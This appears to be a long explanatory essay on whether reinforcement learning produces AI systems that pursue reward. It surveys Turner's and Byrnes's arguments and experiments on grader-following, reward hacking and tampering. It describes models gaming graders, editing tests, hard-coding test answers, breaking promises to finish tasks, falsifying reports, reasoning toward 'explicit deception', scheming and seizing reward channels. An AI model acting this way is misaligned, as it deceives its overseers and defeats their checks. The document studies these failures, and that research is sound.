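Approval direction differs from giving a human a veto over an agent that plans for itself. Cohen argues that a veto adds almost no safety, because an agent that aims to gain power must avoid suspicious actions anyway. An approval-directed agent has no long-term aim for the veto to obstruct. But its designers must still trust its learned model of what the human would approve of, which can be ambiguous in the same way as "bridge". The timing of the approval also matters. If the rating comes after the action,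 a single action that changes the rater can earn a high rating, just as final reward favors converting Bob even with one step to go. Asking beforehand what the rater would think of the action removes that incentive.

The drawback is that the agent's plans can be only as good as the human's judgment of individual steps. The value-learning robot with the slate used a step to ask its operator what she wanted, because it could work out that her answer would be worth more than the step. An approval-directed robot asks only if the operator sees the point of a step that makes no direct progress on the task. Cohen considers a similar agent, which learns from people how valuable each of its actions is, and concludes that it would be no more capable than one that imitates a person who stops to think about how promising each action looks.

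That conclusion is too strong when an answer is easier to check than to find. If the robot wrote 7 × 13 beside 91, the operator who mistook 91 for a prime could check the multiplication and then approve of crossing the number out. She cannot check the opening move of a plan this way when the plan's merits will appear only after a hundred steps.

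## Which kind of agent reward training produces

AIXI is defined to pursue reward, and the value learner is defined to pursue an unknown utility function, but nobody defines the goal of a trained neural network this way. Training repeatedly adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, so that rewarded actions become more likely. This process can produce any network that scores well, and two networks with the same scores may act very differently once they can reach the button.

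### The 2013 exchange

In the online discussion that introduced the blackboard robot, one participant compared a trained machine to a person who refuses a dopamine drip. The person may know that the drip would be more rewarding than anything else in life, but judges it by goals they already have. The participant expected a machine to come to understand its reward, early on, as doing what humans want. It would then judge every later idea by that understanding, and would reject the idea of pressing the button itself. On this view, learning is like climbing a hill in a landscape with many hills. The machine builds its intelligence on the first hill it climbs, and may later see a higher one but have no reason to go there. The participant granted that AIXI would not get stuck like this, but thought most realistic training methods would.

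One participant replied that this described a value learner, a different agent model from AIXI. Another called the first step "a sheer fantasy of convenience", because getting a learner to form the intended category from examples is the hard part. Like the "bridge" labels, presses for primes are ambiguous, since they also fit "whatever puts a 1 in the cell".

The first participant answered by separating three goals. The intended goal is what the designers have in mind, such as doing what humans want. The literal goal is whatever would earn the most reward under the training setup, such as seizing the button. The third is the goal that training instills, which may match neither of the others. People who predict that the machine will seize the button assume that training instills the literal goal, which is as naive as assuming that it instills the intended one. The participant conceded that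 nobody could say what the third goal would be without knowing the details of the training method, but guessed that it would be close to the intended goal if the machine behaved well early on.

The label "value learner" doesn't really fit this machine. A value learner is still learning what to value from the operator's button presses, whereas this machine's goal is already fixed. If it learned to write primes and the operator now wants squares, her presses are of no use to it. It is closer to a utility agent, except that training wrote its utility function and nobody can read it. This makes it a third kind of agent, which fits neither model.

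Two other participants argued about the robot's inner workings. One thought training would give the robot a model of the arm, the chalk and the board, followed by a check for primes. The robot would choose the movement that scored highest on this check, and pressing the button would not raise the score. The other pointed out that the learning algorithm would keep running. If the operator started rewarding square numbers, the robot would switch to those, and if its arm were ever knocked into the button, it would learn to press it again. The first participant accepted this, but they still disagreed about whether a robot that had never pressed the button would foresee that pressing it was worthwhile.

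### What reward does to a network

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the best-known case for the first side, Alex Turner argues that reinforcement learning will probably not produce reward optimizers. He defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. Such a robot would prefer an empty board with a 1 in the cell to a board full of primes with a broken button.

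His first premise concerns what the reward signal does. In the simplest method of the kind he discusses, the robot takes an action *a*, receives a reward *r*, and the training program changes the parameters θ by

$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\,r\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(a)$$

As in decoupled approval, the last factor is the direction that makes the action more likely, and the reward and the constant α determine how far the parameters move in that direction. The network does not need to receive *r* as an input, and nothing in the formula gives it the goal of making *r* large. Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater" to avoid implying that the agent must enjoy it.

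A system trained on reward does not necessarily pursue reward. Training selects for high reward, but the resulting network may have any goal that led to high reward during training. Some critics objected that alignment researchers had understood this for years. The point also leaves open which goal the network ends up pursuing.

In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to "model-free" policy-gradient methods, which adjust behavior directly instead of training a system to plan with a model of the world.

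### Whether the network thinks about reward

The second premise is that training strengthens whatever the network was already computing when the reward arrived. Suppose a robot earns reward for putting trash in a can. It recognizes a piece of trash and grabs it, and the update strengthens the recognizing and the grabbing. If it had instead grabbed the trash because it expected a reward, the update would have strengthened its tendency to act on such expectations. Turner regards this as the most direct way for a network to become reward-seeking, but sees no reason why an untrained network would start acting on expected reward. He asks why, if the trash can is in a blue room, we shouldn't equally worry that the robot will learn to pursue blue walls.

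A feature that accompanies reward in one example, such as the color of a room, may be absent in the next. In the first few examples, the task and the reward usually go together, so a learner might come to pursue the task, the reward or some of each. Later examples in which they differ always favor pursuing the reward.

The premise is even weaker for language models, because they first learn to predict enormous amounts of text, including text about reinforcement learning, and so have a concept of reward before they receive any. In 2022, Turner noted that he had not analyzed this case. By late 2025, he no longer endorsed the argument that thoughts about reward would come too late to become a system's main goal, and he considered reward-seeking more likely than before. One of his reasons was that a model may be trained on claims that clever AIs always chase reward, come to regard itself as a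 clever AI, and act accordingly. He still predicted that ordinary training would not spontaneously turn a system into a reward optimizer.

A trash-collecting robot with no concept of reward must happen to think about reward before training can reinforce that thinking. But a language model can start training already able to think about both reward and the task itself, and training then determines which way of thinking prevails.

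### Exploration and the grader's mistakes

Textbooks contain proofs that certain learning algorithms eventually learn a policy that earns the most reward possible. If those proofs applied to the robot, it would eventually jam the button regardless of what it thought about first. But the proofs require the agent to try every action often enough, and Turner points out that a real agent that did this would soon destroy itself. Human learning doesn't force people to try every action either, such as traveling across the world to try cocaine.

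The update formula shows how much depends on this. Suppose the robot has just two options, pressing the button, which always brings 1, and writing, which brings 0.7 on average. Let *p* be the probability that it presses. If a single parameter sets the log-odds of pressing, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the average change in that parameter at each step is

$$\alpha\,p(1-p)(1-0.7)$$

When *p* is tiny, the change is tiny too. With α at 1 and every step following this average, the robot takes the following times to reach the point where it presses half the time:

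| Chance of pressing at the start | Steps until it presses half the time |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 360 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 33,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3.3 million |
| 0 | never |

A robot will therefore learn to press the button fairly soon if it sometimes bumps it by accident, but it won't learn this from experience if it never touches the button. Turner advises keeping the robot away from the button until it can understand how pressing the button would affect it.

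Designers can keep the robot away from a physical button, but not from the mistakes of the grader, the person or program that scores its output. The researcher Steven Byrnes points out that a person can avoid a nicotine habit by never having a cigarette, whereas a system trained on imperfect judgments keeps meeting cases in which reward doesn't match helpfulness. Each time the operator mistakes 91 for a prime and presses the button, she trains the robot to write numbers she thinks are prime, whether or not they are. Limited exploration protects the intended goal only if the reward matches that goal in everything the robot tries.

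Training on mistaken presses need not teach a robot to care about the memory cell, though. A robot that learned to write numbers that look prime to the operator would exploit her weak arithmetic, but it might have no interest in putting a strip of metal across the wire. The training rules out "primes" as the best account of the reward, but it doesn't determine which later link in the channel should replace it.

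Byrnes suggests that a learner comes to value the last thing it notices before the reward. He studies hypothetical systems that learn somewhat as a brain does, planning with a learned model of the world and a learned sense of what is good. Suppose a machine hands a person a cookie whenever a wispy cloud passes. The person comes to want cookies and would happily open the machine and take them all. Now suppose that a hidden device instead stimulates the person's brain whenever they look at a wispy cloud. They come to like looking at wispy clouds, and learning about the device would not immediately change that. Similarly, a robot that watches its operator press a reward button will probably come to value the press, and will then want to grab the button or force her to press it, but a robot that a hidden program scores from a security camera might not come to value the scoring. The blackboard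 example is therefore unusually favorable to the prediction that the robot will try to control the button.

Even complete exploration would not determine what an agent pursues. Byrnes imagines an agent that has tried everything in its small world and now recharges batteries under exactly the conditions that bring the most reward. It may be pursuing reward, or it may be pursuing recharged batteries under those conditions. Its behavior could differ between the two cases only in a situation it has never met.

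### Protecting a goal from further training

Suppose the robot has already learned to pursue primes when it finds out about the button. Turner's third premise is that it would leave the button alone, because pressing it would change the robot's parameters so that it wrote fewer primes. The realistic agent kept its utility function for the same reason. Turner thinks this reasoning applies to most goals a system might have and explains why most people don't become addicts.

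The reasoning assumes that the system has a fairly definite goal and understands its own training. A participant in the 2013 discussion doubted that training would make a system prefer to keep its goals, because such a system would adapt more slowly than its rivals. Byrnes adds that people are a poor comparison. He thinks some human rewards, especially those behind social instincts and self-image, depend on what a person is thinking. A machine whose reward depends only on its visible behavior has nothing similar to keep its motives stable.

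How a system would protect its goal also depends on how training works. If training updates the system after every experience, the system should avoid rewarding experiences that would change its goal, as a person avoids an addictive drug. If training instead runs whole episodes (separate attempts at a task) and strengthens whatever produced the highest scores, the system should preserve its goal by scoring as highly as it can, even if that means doing things it doesn't value.

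Byrnes worked through these questions by writing a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist, without knowing at the start which he agreed with. Both gave up several of their arguments. An argument that neither had started with persuaded him that brain-like systems rewarded only for visible behavior would scheme, meaning they would act cooperative while looking for a chance to escape control.

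### What selection favors

An older argument, which leaves out the details of learning, is that training keeps whatever earns reward, so in the end it should keep agents that pursue reward. Turner replies that the same reasoning would wrongly predict that people care mostly about passing on their genes, because evolution selected for that. Selection for reward also selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If the robot earns reward only at a goal square, and that square is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for agents that go to red objects.

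The evolutionary comparison is weak evidence, since a brain does much more than search for behavior that earns reward. The second point holds only as long as primes and presses always occur together. Suppose a robot that aims for primes earns a press 70% of the time, while one that aims for presses skips the arithmetic, writes anything that looks prime to the operator, and earns a press 95% of the time. Training favors the second robot, even over a true value learner, which would realize that the operator doesn't want a number like 91 that only looks prime and would pass up the press. The better a system understands its grader, the more often it will notice such chances.

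Pursuing the grader's approval has another advantage when training covers many tasks. With a thousand kinds of task, a habit that helps with only one gets strengthened in one update out of a thousand. A habit of working out what the grader rewards and then doing it can get strengthened in all of them, if what the system learns on one task carries over to the next. It also helps on the first attempt at a new task, when the system has no habit specific to that task. Turner acknowledged in his essay that a broad curriculum might strengthen reward-based thinking in this way, but he answered that it selects just as strongly for agents that simply do the rewarded activities.

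*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) generalizes this stalemate. People have predicted that powerful systems will pursue reward, have a patchwork of learned habits, or have almost arbitrary long-term goals. All three predictions have the same justification, that a system with such motivations would behave in ways that reinforcement learning favors. Here a motivation is a pattern that pushes the system toward actions it believes will lead to a certain result. Redwood Research, the AI safety organization that published the work, treats this as a way of predicting outputs from inputs, without claiming that the network has a component corresponding to a motive.

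The example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a score from a reward model. A pattern that earns more reward in training has more influence on what the system does once people use it. Three families of motivation do about equally well:

- Fitness-seekers pursue that influence itself, or something that leads directly to it, such as reward.
- Schemers pursue a long-term goal of their own and want the influence as a means to it.
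- Kludges are collections of narrower motivations, such as writing the expected test answers straight into the code and flattering the user, that happen to add up to a high score.

Since all three produce nearly the same behavior in training, the rewards cannot determine which of them a system has. That depends on other considerations, such as which motivation is simplest for a network to represent. These considerations favor reward-seeking because it is a simple goal that needs no extra reasoning about distant consequences. But Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) observes that they also favor several close relatives of reward-seeking. A classic reward-seeker wants high reward in the current episode, but Redwood's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* notes that another system might instead pursue high reinforcement for each action.

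This comparison covers only systems that score about as well as possible. It excludes the 2013 machine, which stays on its first hill even after seeing a higher one. The main remaining disagreement is whether training leaves such machines on their first hill or eventually pushes them off it. Under the selection model, training eventually pushes them off.

### Planning with a learned reward model

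Some systems learn to predict their reward and then search for the plan with the highest predicted reward. Turner's argument is much weaker for these systems, because they are designed to maximize predicted reward.

A more powerful planner searches more plans, so it is also more likely to choose one that the learned reward model scores too high. Suppose the model scores almost every plan between 0 and 1, but mistakenly gives a 5 to one plan in 10,000. A planner that looks at 100 plans has about a 1% chance of finding one of these mistakes. A planner that looks at 100,000 will almost certainly find one, and will choose it because it scores highest.

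The result depends on what the model has learned to predict. If it has correctly learned that reward comes from the memory cell, the planner finds the jammed button, as AIXI would. If it has learned to score pictures of the board, the planner may find a meaningless scrawl that the model scores higher than any prime. The robot would then fill the board with scrawls, which are not primes and do not lead to button presses. Continued training would correct this mistake, but only after the robot had acted on it.

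An agent that plans with a faulty reward model can still pursue a bizarre goal competently if the model is wrong in a consistent way, because consistent errors give the planner a consistent goal. If the errors are erratic, the agent may become too confused to do much harm, as some people hope.

### When control comes within reach

Suppose a trained system finds out for the first time that it could control its own reward. The goals that training might have instilled lead to different predictions:

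| What the system pursues | What it does about the channel |
|---|---|
| Reward | Takes control if it expects more reward that way |
| Primes, or another goal learned early | Leaves the signal alone, or stops it from changing that goal |
| What the operator wants, as a value learner | Keeps the signal honest while it has something to learn |
| A collection of habits | Tampers only if one of the habits happens to extend that far |
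| A long-term goal of its own | Behaves well until control would serve that goal |

Carlsmith (2023) writes in *Scheming AIs* that systems that seek reward on the episode will plausibly try to seize control of the reward process, but he considers schemers the most frightening class. A reward-seeker's plans depend on the length of the episode. One that cares only about a ten-step episode may leave the button alone, as the skilled blackboard robot did.

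Whether a system reaches for the button is therefore not a reliable sign of whether it seeks reward. In a footnote to Turner's essay, Quintin Pope says that a system with other goals would probably still want control of the button, so that nobody could use it to change those goals. The system's behavior after it took control would be more informative. Under the simple update rule, a reward of 0 leaves the parameters unchanged, so a robot protecting its interest in primes would hold the cell at 0 or cut the wire and go back to writing. A reward-seeker would hold the cell at 1.

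Turner has since said what evidence would make him count his prediction as wrong. A system trained with standard reinforcement learning, and not instructed to maximize reward, would have to be shown giving up the task to get more reward in over 70% of cases across varied settings, when it could instead have done the task without the extra reward. It would also have to interfere with the reward signal itself, so finding an unintended way to pass the tests would not count. His critics expect that the same motive could lead a system to game the tests while it can't alter the score and to tamper with the score once it can.

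The two sides also disagree about the effects of further training. If early goals last, a system that has understood its reward channel and left it alone should continue to do so, and greater intelligence should make it better at protecting those goals. If training instead keeps shifting the system's goals toward whatever best predicts reward, each grading mistake weakens the early goals a little more, and the system may later interfere with a channel it once left alone.

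## Tests of reward-seeking in trained systems

Suppose a program, instead of the operator, now checks the blackboard and presses the robot's button. It presses the button when the robot writes a prime, which is also what the operator wants. A robot that follows the program and a robot that follows the operator will both write 7. Watching them write more primes won't tell us which robot is which, because they would act differently only if the program rewarded something other than what the operator wants.

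A trained language model that aims for its grader's approval can score as well as one that aims to do what its developers want, because the grader usually rewards what the developers intended. Even when the grader rewards something the developers didn't intend, the model may not know it. To find out which aim a model has, researchers have to control what it believes the grader rewards and what it believes the developers want.

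In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (July 2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Under this definition, a model can be more reward-seeking on coding tasks than in ordinary conversation.

### Changing what a model believes

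The simplest test is to state the grader's preference in the prompt. In one example, a user asks for an odd number, but text attached to the request shows that a grader will reward an even one. In tests of this general kind, two checkpoints (copies saved partway through training) of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did what the grader would reward in 39–42% of cases.

Such tests are easy to game. One model recognized the setup and said it should side with the users because graders would reward that, so it looked loyal to the users even though it was following the grader.

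A model's written reasoning can also leave out beliefs that affect its behavior. Højmark and colleagues cite a report by the AI company Anthropic on its model Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the network's internal activity detected signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. When researchers suppressed the internal representation of the grader in another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, the model earned less reward in training, so at least some of its reward had depended on that representation.

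The team therefore changed the models' beliefs through further training. They had a language model write thousands of documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers, that all describe a world where a certain claim is true. They then trained the model under test to predict this text, and it came to treat the claim as a fact. The documents describe only what somebody rewards or prefers, never how AI models respond, so they give the model no behavior to imitate.

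Their first version of the test taught a model what one party preferred and measured how much its behavior changed. It failed because a model could infer that the party it served shared that preference. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European Union law required a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. Similarly, a robot that serves its operator might start writing squares after learning that the program rewards them, because it infers that she wants squares too.

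The final version teaches the model two opposite preferences at once. One copy of the model learns that the grader *G* prefers some feature *f* and that another party *D* prefers its opposite, ¬*f*. A second copy learns the reverse. If *R* is the rate at which a copy's output shows *f*, the measurement is

$$\text{gap}=R(G_f,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},D_f)$$

Suppose *f* is the use of single quotation marks in code. If the copies use them 90% and 60% of the time, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favor. The gap is zero for a model that ignores both parties and negative for a model that follows the other party.

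The team mostly reports the gap in log-odds, because a rate already near 0% or 100% can't move much closer to that limit. On this scale, a rise from 50% to 90% is the same size as a rise from 90% to about 98.8%, since each multiplies the odds by nine.

They compared the grader with three other parties: the users of coding assistants, OpenAI's leadership, and EU law, which they included as a control because a coding model has little reason to care about it. The features were three Python style choices, including whether to use single or double quotation marks. None of these choices has a right answer, so a model has no strong reason of its own to prefer either option.

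### Validation on models with known aims

To check the method on models with known aims, the researchers trained three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method correctly identified the party each version was trained to please in every comparison. For instance, the version trained to please the grader favored the grader by 81 points when the documents gave the grader and users opposing preferences on one of the style features.

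On the other three sets of tasks, it gave the wrong result for the user-pleasing version, which appeared to favor the grader slightly over users. The researchers attribute this more to how that version was trained than to the measurement, partly because the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned toward the grader. The user-pleasing version did lean more toward users than the original, as it should have.

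The method is therefore more reliable for comparing how much two models follow the grader than for showing whom a single model follows. Any bias in the documents, such as the grader's preferences being easier to believe, would affect the result for a single model but should largely cancel out when researchers compare two models trained on the same documents. Success on these versions is also limited evidence about other models, because a small amount of training may have taught these versions only a surface habit of pleasing somebody.

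### The o3 training run

The researchers then tested four checkpoints from a training run that used reinforcement learning to improve o3's capabilities and included no safety training. The results therefore don't describe the o3 that the public used. The researchers trained 36 separate copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three features, six pairs of parties and two directions.

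Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favor grew from the early checkpoint to the late one, whichever of three other parties the documents set against the grader. In each case, the researchers' estimate of the probability of a real increase rounded to 1.000. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two of the other parties against each other, so training had made the model more sensitive to the grader in particular.

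The increase varied by task. It was clear on short Python problems, but on coding tasks with an ethical dilemma, there was only a 17% probability that the model favored the grader over users more than before. The researchers don't know why. These tasks may prompt less reward-seeking, or the model may not recall the documents while doing them.

The team also ran a test with more at stake than the use of quotation marks. A model has to finish a coding task with a file-editing tool, but it can get the access it needs only by promising its supervisor never to use that tool. It can keep its promise and admit failure, or break it and finish the task. One copy of each checkpoint learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other copy learned the reverse.

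The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise. For comparison, it includes two ideal agents that fully believe the documents. One cares only about the grader's reward, and the other is a value learner that treats the leadership's preference as conclusive evidence of what people want.

| | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
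|---|---|---|
| Ideal reward-seeking agent | 100% | 0% |
| Ideal value learner | 0% | 100% |
| Early o3 checkpoint | 40% | 24% |
| Late o3 checkpoint | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint came close to the ideal reward-seeking agent, while the early one responded only weakly to the difference. In a second test, a model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying a report to a regulator. The gap was again small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one.

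The late checkpoint had broken promises about as often before reading the documents, so the 87% does not mean that the documents taught it to do so. Learning that the grader rewards honesty did change its behavior. It then kept its promise in 91% of cases, even though it had also learned that the leadership wanted the task finished. Judged only on those results, it would have looked like an honest model.

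A value learner could in principle produce the same numbers if it believed that the grader revealed what OpenAI really wanted and that the leadership's statements did not. One example of the model's reasoning suggests that this is not what happened. It includes a reminder that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, a prediction that the grader would not pass an honest answer, and a description of the model's own plan as "explicit deception". But the researchers picked this example for its clarity, so it does not show how often the model reasoned this way.

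The late checkpoint resembles a reward-seeking agent only in whose preference it follows. Breaking the promise completed the task without interfering with the reward channel, so the result is not the evidence that Turner said would change his mind.

### Other explanations for the trend

The late checkpoint may simply have been better at using what it had read. It mentioned the documents' content more often in its reasoning. Among the 20% of answers with the longest reasoning on ten of the task sets, about 11% of the late checkpoint's answers mentioned that content, compared with 1% of the early checkpoint's.

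The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only answers in which the model correctly recalled a party's preference and confused none of them. The average gap still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997 against each of the other parties. This supports the researchers' interpretation, but it relies on very little data from the early checkpoint. On each of those ten task sets, at most 1.1% of that checkpoint's answers remained, and on several none did.

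Every checkpoint could answer direct questions about who preferred what, so the late checkpoint had not learned the documents better than the early one. It rated the documents as slightly less realistic, but the drop was similar for all the parties and gave the grader no clear advantage.

Another possibility is that a better programmer thinks more about code quality, a topic more closely related to graders than to users or executives. The team suggests testing this with a grader that opposes Python's official style guide, but has not done so. The gap grew in scenarios about shutdown, fraud and oversight, which makes this explanation less likely, though the model was still writing code in all of them.

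Each rate comes from a single trained copy. To see how much rates vary between copies, the researchers trained five copies of a smaller model on different samples of documents for the same setting. The final rates ranged from 82% to 86%, but any two samples shared more than 80% of their documents, so copies trained on entirely different documents might vary more.

### Models trained to cheat

Redwood Research supplied two models that it had trained by reinforcement learning on coding tasks, rewarding them for passing automatic tests. Both had learned to edit the tests instead of solving the problems. Because the tests were used to compute the reward, they were part of the reward channel, and editing them was reward tampering. But a model could do this from a narrow habit of editing test files, without seeking reward in general.

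The documents about coding style help to separate these possibilities, because they say nothing about editing tests. A model with only the narrow habit should be no more sensitive to the grader's taste in code than it was before. On short Python problems, the average gap in the grader's favor for one style feature was:

| Model | Before training that rewarded cheating | After |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
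| Kimi K2.5, another open-weight model | 2 points | 15 points |

After this training, gpt-oss-120b resembles a reward-seeking agent about as closely as the late o3 checkpoint does. It learned to cheat on tests and became far more responsive to a grader's preferences on an unrelated matter, as one would expect from selection arguments. Kimi K2.5 moved in the same direction but is still closer to a collection of habits than to a reward-seeking agent. Redwood independently got the impression that the training had changed gpt-oss-120b more deeply than Kimi K2.5.

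However, greater sensitivity to the grader did not come with more tampering. After the models had also read the documents, the team gave both a coding task with one test that no honest solution could pass. Kimi K2.5 edited the test file in 13% of attempts, compared with 0% for the version that had never learned to cheat. The more reward-seeking gpt-oss-120b did so in only 2%, the same as its original version. It more often wrote a solution with a special case that returned the answer required by the impossible test, which is usually classed as gaming rather than tampering.

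### What the measurement cannot distinguish

Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it wants the grader's approval for its own sake, like AIXI, or as a means to something else, like a schemer. Their test cannot distinguish these cases, because both kinds of model do what they think the grader rewards as long as a grader is present. They would behave differently once the grader could no longer affect what the schemer cared about.

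The test can also miss reward-seeking. The team had to revise its documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, so a small gap in a new model could mean either that the model ignores its grader or that the documents failed to change its beliefs. The team searched all the answers in the study for signs that a model doubted its new beliefs and found no clear case, but a more capable model might notice that somebody had altered its beliefs and hide how it would otherwise behave.

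All the o3 results come from one training run, and most of the tasks were short. The results show that capability training can make a model more reward-seeking, but they don't show how often this happens or what the same model would do on a project lasting weeks.

### Experiments on tampering

Højmark and colleagues warn that a reward-seeker may eventually try to seize the reward process itself. In support, they cite an earlier study of reward tampering in language models, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), by Denison and colleagues. Such tampering would be consistent with reward-seeking, but a system with other goals might also want control of the reward channel.

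*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) found that models that learned to exploit their rewards also misbehaved in situations unlike their training. A set of narrow habits would not explain this. Simple reward-seeking would not explain it either, because an agent that seeks only reward has no reason to misbehave where it expects no reward for it. The models therefore only partly resemble AIXI, which is such an agent. Telling a model during training that the exploit is acceptable partly prevents the misbehavior from spreading. This suggests that the spread depends on whether the model thinks it is going against its developers' wishes, as well as on the reward signal.

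In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (June 2026), Çağatan and Zhao converted a set of small grid environments from 2017 into text for language models. Each environment records the observed reward and a hidden score that measures how well the agent did what the designers wanted. The prompt shows the grid and the available moves but doesn't explain the goal or the rewards.

One environment closely resembles the delusion box. The agent should water tomato plants, but a bucket on the grid can make every plant look watered. Four models played without any training on the task:

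| Model | Observed reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.7 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.8 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Çağatan and Zhao interpret the large differences for the two GPT models as consistent with exploiting the false view. However, an ideal reward-seeking agent that understood the bucket would have come close to the highest possible observed reward, about 55, and no model reached a quarter of that. The models may have used the bucket without knowing what it did, so their behavior only loosely resembles that of the theory's reward-seeking agent.

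In another environment, a shortcut carries a penalty only while a supervisor is present. A reward-seeking agent that knew this would take the shortcut when the supervisor was away and the longer route when the supervisor was present. All four models took the shortcut in both cases. Their observed reward exceeded their hidden score, but because their behavior did not depend on the supervisor, it was not reward-seeking in the sense that Højmark and colleagues measure.

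Good behavior could also be accidental. In a third environment, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a high hidden score for not resisting a tile that could shut it down. Its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile for an object to collect.

Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models by reinforcement learning on four of the environments, but not the one with the bucket. In a boat race that gives reward for crossing arrows, the models learned to step back and forth over one arrow. Two of the larger models ended with an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden score near 0. Completing laps would have given a hidden score of about 50. In the shortcut environment, prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed the same kind of failure.

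The trained models settled on the first rewarded behavior they found and never tried the alternative. This fits the 2013 account of a learner that stays at the first local optimum it reaches, except that here the optimum was an exploit. The models resemble collections of habits more than AIXI, which would have considered the untried options.

In August 2026, METR, which evaluates AI systems, concluded that OpenAI agents that had attacked the AI company Hugging Face were trying to understand how an evaluation's scorer worked, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. A reward-seeking agent would be expected to take an interest in the scorer, but so would an agent that wanted to pass the evaluation for some other reason.

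### Systems built as value learners

Far fewer experiments have tested systems designed to be uncertain about what people want. The most ambitious tested an assistant that helps people build houses in a version of Minecraft. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) sets this up as an assistance game. The person can see a plan of the finished house, but the assistant has to infer it from what the person does. There are more than 10^400 possible plans, whereas earlier experiments used around ten possible goals or fewer.

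The pair gains 1 point for each correct change to the building and loses 1 for each incorrect change, so the assistant does better to wait and watch until it is more than 50% sure that a block belongs in a given spot.

A standard reinforcement learning method failed at this. Early in training, the assistant had no information about the plan and placed most of its blocks incorrectly, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from choosing what to do. Its neural network uses everything that has happened so far to estimate the probability of each type of block at each location and to predict the person's next action. A planner then uses these predictions to simulate sequences of moves and picks a promising one.

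With a simulated person, AssistanceZero built about 26% of the house and reduced the person's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert built about 3%. Real participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human expert.

The assistant also learned from corrections. In one case it built the walls too high, and when the person removed one of the extra blocks, the assistant removed the rest. A system that only followed instructions would have had no reason to do this. The assistant treated the correction as evidence about the whole plan, as a value learner should.

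AssistanceZero resembles the formal value learner more closely than any other system tested here. It assigns explicit probabilities to different goals, updates them based on what a person does, and chooses actions by their expected value. But its updating is a learned approximation of Bayesian reasoning, trained on simulated people whose goals were available to the training program.

The experiment did not test whether the assistant would tamper with its evidence, because the assistant could only move, place blocks and break them, and none of these actions could change the score or the plan. Like the blackboard robot whose arm cannot reach the button, it behaved well when it had no way to tamper.

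In one variation of their experiment with the standard method, Laidlaw and colleagues tried to make learning easier by rewarding the assistant only for the correct blocks it placed itself. They warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building so that it could place the blocks instead. It would then no longer share the person's goal, though it would still need to learn the plan.

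The theory's guarantees also assume that the players find the best strategy. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) notes that existing algorithms, including AssistanceZero, perform well in practice, but that designing algorithms that provably play assistance games optimally is still an open problem.

Laidlaw and colleagues propose training language models in a similar way. A simulated user would have a task that the assistant doesn't know, and after the two talked, another language model that knew the task would judge the result. The assistant would have a reason to ask questions, and it would gain nothing by fooling the user if the judge noticed. But because the judge would be a grader, training could produce either an assistant that tries to learn what the user wants or one that tries to learn what the judge rewards. The two would behave alike whenever the judge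 was right.

Developers more often try to give language models good values by training them on a written description of how they should behave. Because the developers choose the values in advance, the result is closer to a utility agent than to a value learner in the formal sense. A utility agent should resist changes to its goal if it understands what those changes would do. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained models on rules that included never gaming an evaluation, but the models still learned to cheat when they were then rewarded for it in coding tasks.
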